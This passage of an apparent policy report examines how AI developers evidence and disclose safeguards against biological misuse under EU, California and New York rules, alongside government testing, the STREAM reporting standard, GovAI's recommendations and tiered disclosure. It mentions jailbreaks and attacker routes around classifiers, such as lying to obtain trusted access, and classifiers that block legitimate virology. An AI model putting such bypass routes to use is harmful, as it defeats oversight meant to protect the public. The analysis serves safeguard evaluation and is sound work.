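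| How much do the classifiers reduce the risk? | A comparison between the protected model and its full capability | A summary of the risk assessment and its results |
| Do they work against a determined attacker? | Tests under attack, with the safeguards' limitations | A description of how the company reviews its safeguards |
| Has anyone else checked? | Independent evaluation, with some exceptions | A statement of how far third parties were involved |
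| What would overturn the claim? | Conditions listed in advance | Nothing specific to the claim |

In the EU, the company would have to supplement the 95% figure by showing what an attacker could achieve with the unprotected model and explaining why the remaining 5% doesn't matter. If the red team consisted of a few people working for a week, the safety margin would have to account for that limited testing. The company might state that its argument would no longer hold if a public jailbreak kept working for more than ten days. The AI Office could then ask for more sample answers, test the model itself, or reject the company's definition of acceptable risk.

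In California, the company could probably publish the claim with a short summary of the assessment and say that no third party took part. But if its framework required outside testing, it would have broken the law by skipping it. It could also be in trouble for making a misleading claim if the 95% figure, though correct, came from requests resembling the classifiers' training data and it had left out a result of 60% on unfamiliar requests. New York would require much the same evidence, with more detail in the framework.

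The lists of required contents in the state laws and the Code do not mention false positives. A company could therefore satisfy all three regimes with a classifier that blocks most legitimate virology, and virologists would learn how strict it is only by using it.

### What government testers can see and do

The British and American government institutes, AISI and CAISI, test models before release, but their access varies. AISI's testers could read OpenAI's policies and its monitors' reasoning when they tested ChatGPT agent, whereas their first test of Fable 5 was brief.

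The institutes sometimes publish their own findings. In 2024 AISI and CAISI's predecessor released a joint report on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that covered its biological capabilities and the strength of its safeguards. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a commentary from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argued that the results revealed significant shortcomings in both. In other cases, including ChatGPT agent, the public has learned about the findings from the developer's system card, where the developer decides how much context to give and which results to emphasise.

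AISI has no regulation to enforce, so it can't order a company to delay a release. It can still influence a release, as when OpenAI made fixes to ChatGPT agent in response to AISI's findings. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act makes release conditional on a CAISI test. A developer can deploy a model despite an unfavourable finding, unless its own framework commits it to wait.

The EU Code requires a signatory to give the AI Office any available reports from its independent evaluators and to explain how their work affected its decision. If a report showed that the classifiers failed easily, the AI Office could require stronger safeguards or ask the company to withdraw the model. The Code allows a company to go without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but the company must then account for the extra uncertainty.

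Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time, which makes their results less reliable. They criticised the Code for requiring "appropriate" access without specifying what that means, and proposed a common way to describe levels of access. The criticism is fair, though the Code does give some detail. It treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations and includes access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. But words such as "adequate" and "as appropriate" qualify most of these requirements, so a company and an evaluator could easily disagree about what they require.

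After releasing a model, signatories to the Code must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to test it and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one the signatories have already assessed. A company can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. Evaluators can therefore publish results that a company would prefer to leave out of its system card.

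### STREAM and the reporting of capability tests

A report is of little use to reviewers if it leaves out how the company ran its tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, based on consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its checklist covers six subjects: the threat a test relates to, how the test works, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the model's results, a comparison such as human performance, and the company's overall interpretation. Its items include how long staff had to study the results before release and whether they disagreed about what the results meant.

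STREAM grades how well a company reports its tests, so a company could get full marks for perfectly describing a poor benchmark. It also leaves out uplift studies and red-teaming, which provide much of the evidence about whether a model helps real people cause harm and whether safeguards hold.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used the standard to grade reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria partly or fully, but individual tests scored much lower.

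| Report | Best result for any single test |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 applicable criteria |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

No report met the other seven criteria. None included an example question, a full account of how testers got the best performance from the model, or a clear statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

Omissions in developers' reports can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct choice per question. With the stricter marking that SecureBio recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have thought the newer model was no better at virology. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, the model beat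 the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although it took an easier version of the virology test than the experts did.

All three graders had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledged that others might score some items differently. To reduce errors, two of them usually graded each test separately before the group discussed it, and they invited the companies to object. They picked some of the most detailed reports available, so a typical report from that period was probably worse.

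Reporting has improved in at least one respect. In 2025, Reed and colleagues noted that OpenAI used indicative thresholds internally and encouraged the company to publish them. OpenAI had done so by the time it released GPT-6 Astra.

### GovAI's common standard for safeguards

STREAM helps readers understand how dangerous an unprotected model might be. For the other half of the decision, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* made seven recommendations in 2026:

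1. Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with results for each category of biological risk and false-positive rates on harmless requests.
2. Report robustness in a standard way, including how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do.
3. Assess the safeguards separately for each major way of offering the model.
4. Specify how safeguards must get stronger as a model's uplift increases within the same capability tier.
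5. Report how the company reassesses and updates its safeguards after new findings.
6. Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more useful to science.
7. Add other forms of oversight wherever trusted access relaxes the restrictions on a model.

The first recommendation would have helped readers of the GPT-6 Astra evaluations, where OpenAI and SecureBio used different prompts and reported very different results. SecureBio's BioTIER could serve as a shared test. But developers might tune their safeguards to any shared test, so an independent organisation would need to keep some prompts secret and replace them regularly.

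Recommendation 3 addresses a weakness that the outage on Anthropic's contractor platforms exposed. Assessing each platform separately might have revealed the problem, which a single verdict on the model would have missed.

The fourth recommendation matters because tiers have become very broad. OpenAI has rated models from ChatGPT agent to GPT-6.2 as High, and a safeguard strong enough for the earliest of these may not be enough for GPT-6.2.

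GovAI also points out that current evaluations concentrate on safeguards in the model itself and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches how reviewers might combine results from all these areas into "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether a deployment's safeguards are adequate against a given kind of attacker. A product's safeguards might be adequate against a lone novice but not against a funded group.

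Averaging the scores of different safeguards can hide a weak one. Suppose a deployment scores 9 out of 10 for its classifiers and 3 for its vetting of trusted users. The average is 6, but an attacker who lies to get trusted access may never face the classifiers. Good monitoring can compensate for a weak classifier, but only because the attacker has to get past both. A safeguard level would be more reliable if reviewers scored each route open to an attacker separately and based the level on the weakest.

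### Detail that helps reviewers or attackers

Reviewers need detail to check a claim, but some of that detail would help an attacker. A description of a successful jailbreak could let novices copy it, and a realistic attack scenario might draw their attention to an approach they hadn't considered. McCaslin and colleagues accept that companies should leave such material out of public reports.

Much of what companies withhold is less sensitive. An overall catch rate doesn't reveal which requests get through, and the size of a red team is almost useless to an attacker. Example questions are also easier to publish than companies' reports suggest. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing a single question with the pathogen's name removed, which would still help readers judge what a test measures.

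GovAI's request for results by category of biological risk is harder to settle because publishing them would reveal weak safeguards to attackers as well as reviewers. If a classifier caught 99% of requests in one category and 70% in another, for example, attackers would know which category to try. A company could give the breakdown to a regulator immediately and publish it once it has fixed the weakness.

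That is a form of tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts of detail. For the imaginary classifier claim, it could work like this:

| Reader | What the company provides | What the reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Thresholds, overall catch and false-positive rates, scale of the red-teaming, accepted level of risk | Whether the conclusion follows from the results, and whether standards slip over time |
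| A regulator | Results by category, attack scenarios, reports on successful jailbreaks | Whether the public version is fair |
| A vetted evaluator | The model with and without safeguards, and the test prompts | Whether the company's results hold up in an independent test |

Under STREAM, a company that withholds a sensitive detail can show it to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and publish that party's statement about what it saw. CSIS likewise recommends that developers disclose enough for an audit without publishing instructions for misuse.

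Tiered disclosure has drawbacks. An evaluator that depends on a company for future access may hesitate to criticise it, and a government office that collects descriptions of jailbreaks becomes a target for spies. The public also has to trust people whose reasoning it can't see. A statement that "an independent expert reviewed our safeguards" is weak evidence by itself. It would be much stronger evidence if it included the expert's name, the versions and documents the expert saw, the time available for the review, and any disagreement with the company's conclusion.

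These drawbacks are worth accepting for attack scenarios and working jailbreaks, because the alternatives are to publish them or let the company be the only judge. The need to keep that material confidential doesn't justify withholding a catch rate or a false-positive rate from the public. The EU already has most of this structure, though the public sees little of the evidence. California and New York have no equivalent of the regulator's tier for public releases, because a developer can redact its evidence and keep the original to itself. New York could add one without a new law, since the RAISE Act lets the state's new office impose further reporting requirements. The office could require developers to submit the unredacted evidence for their safeguards in confidence.
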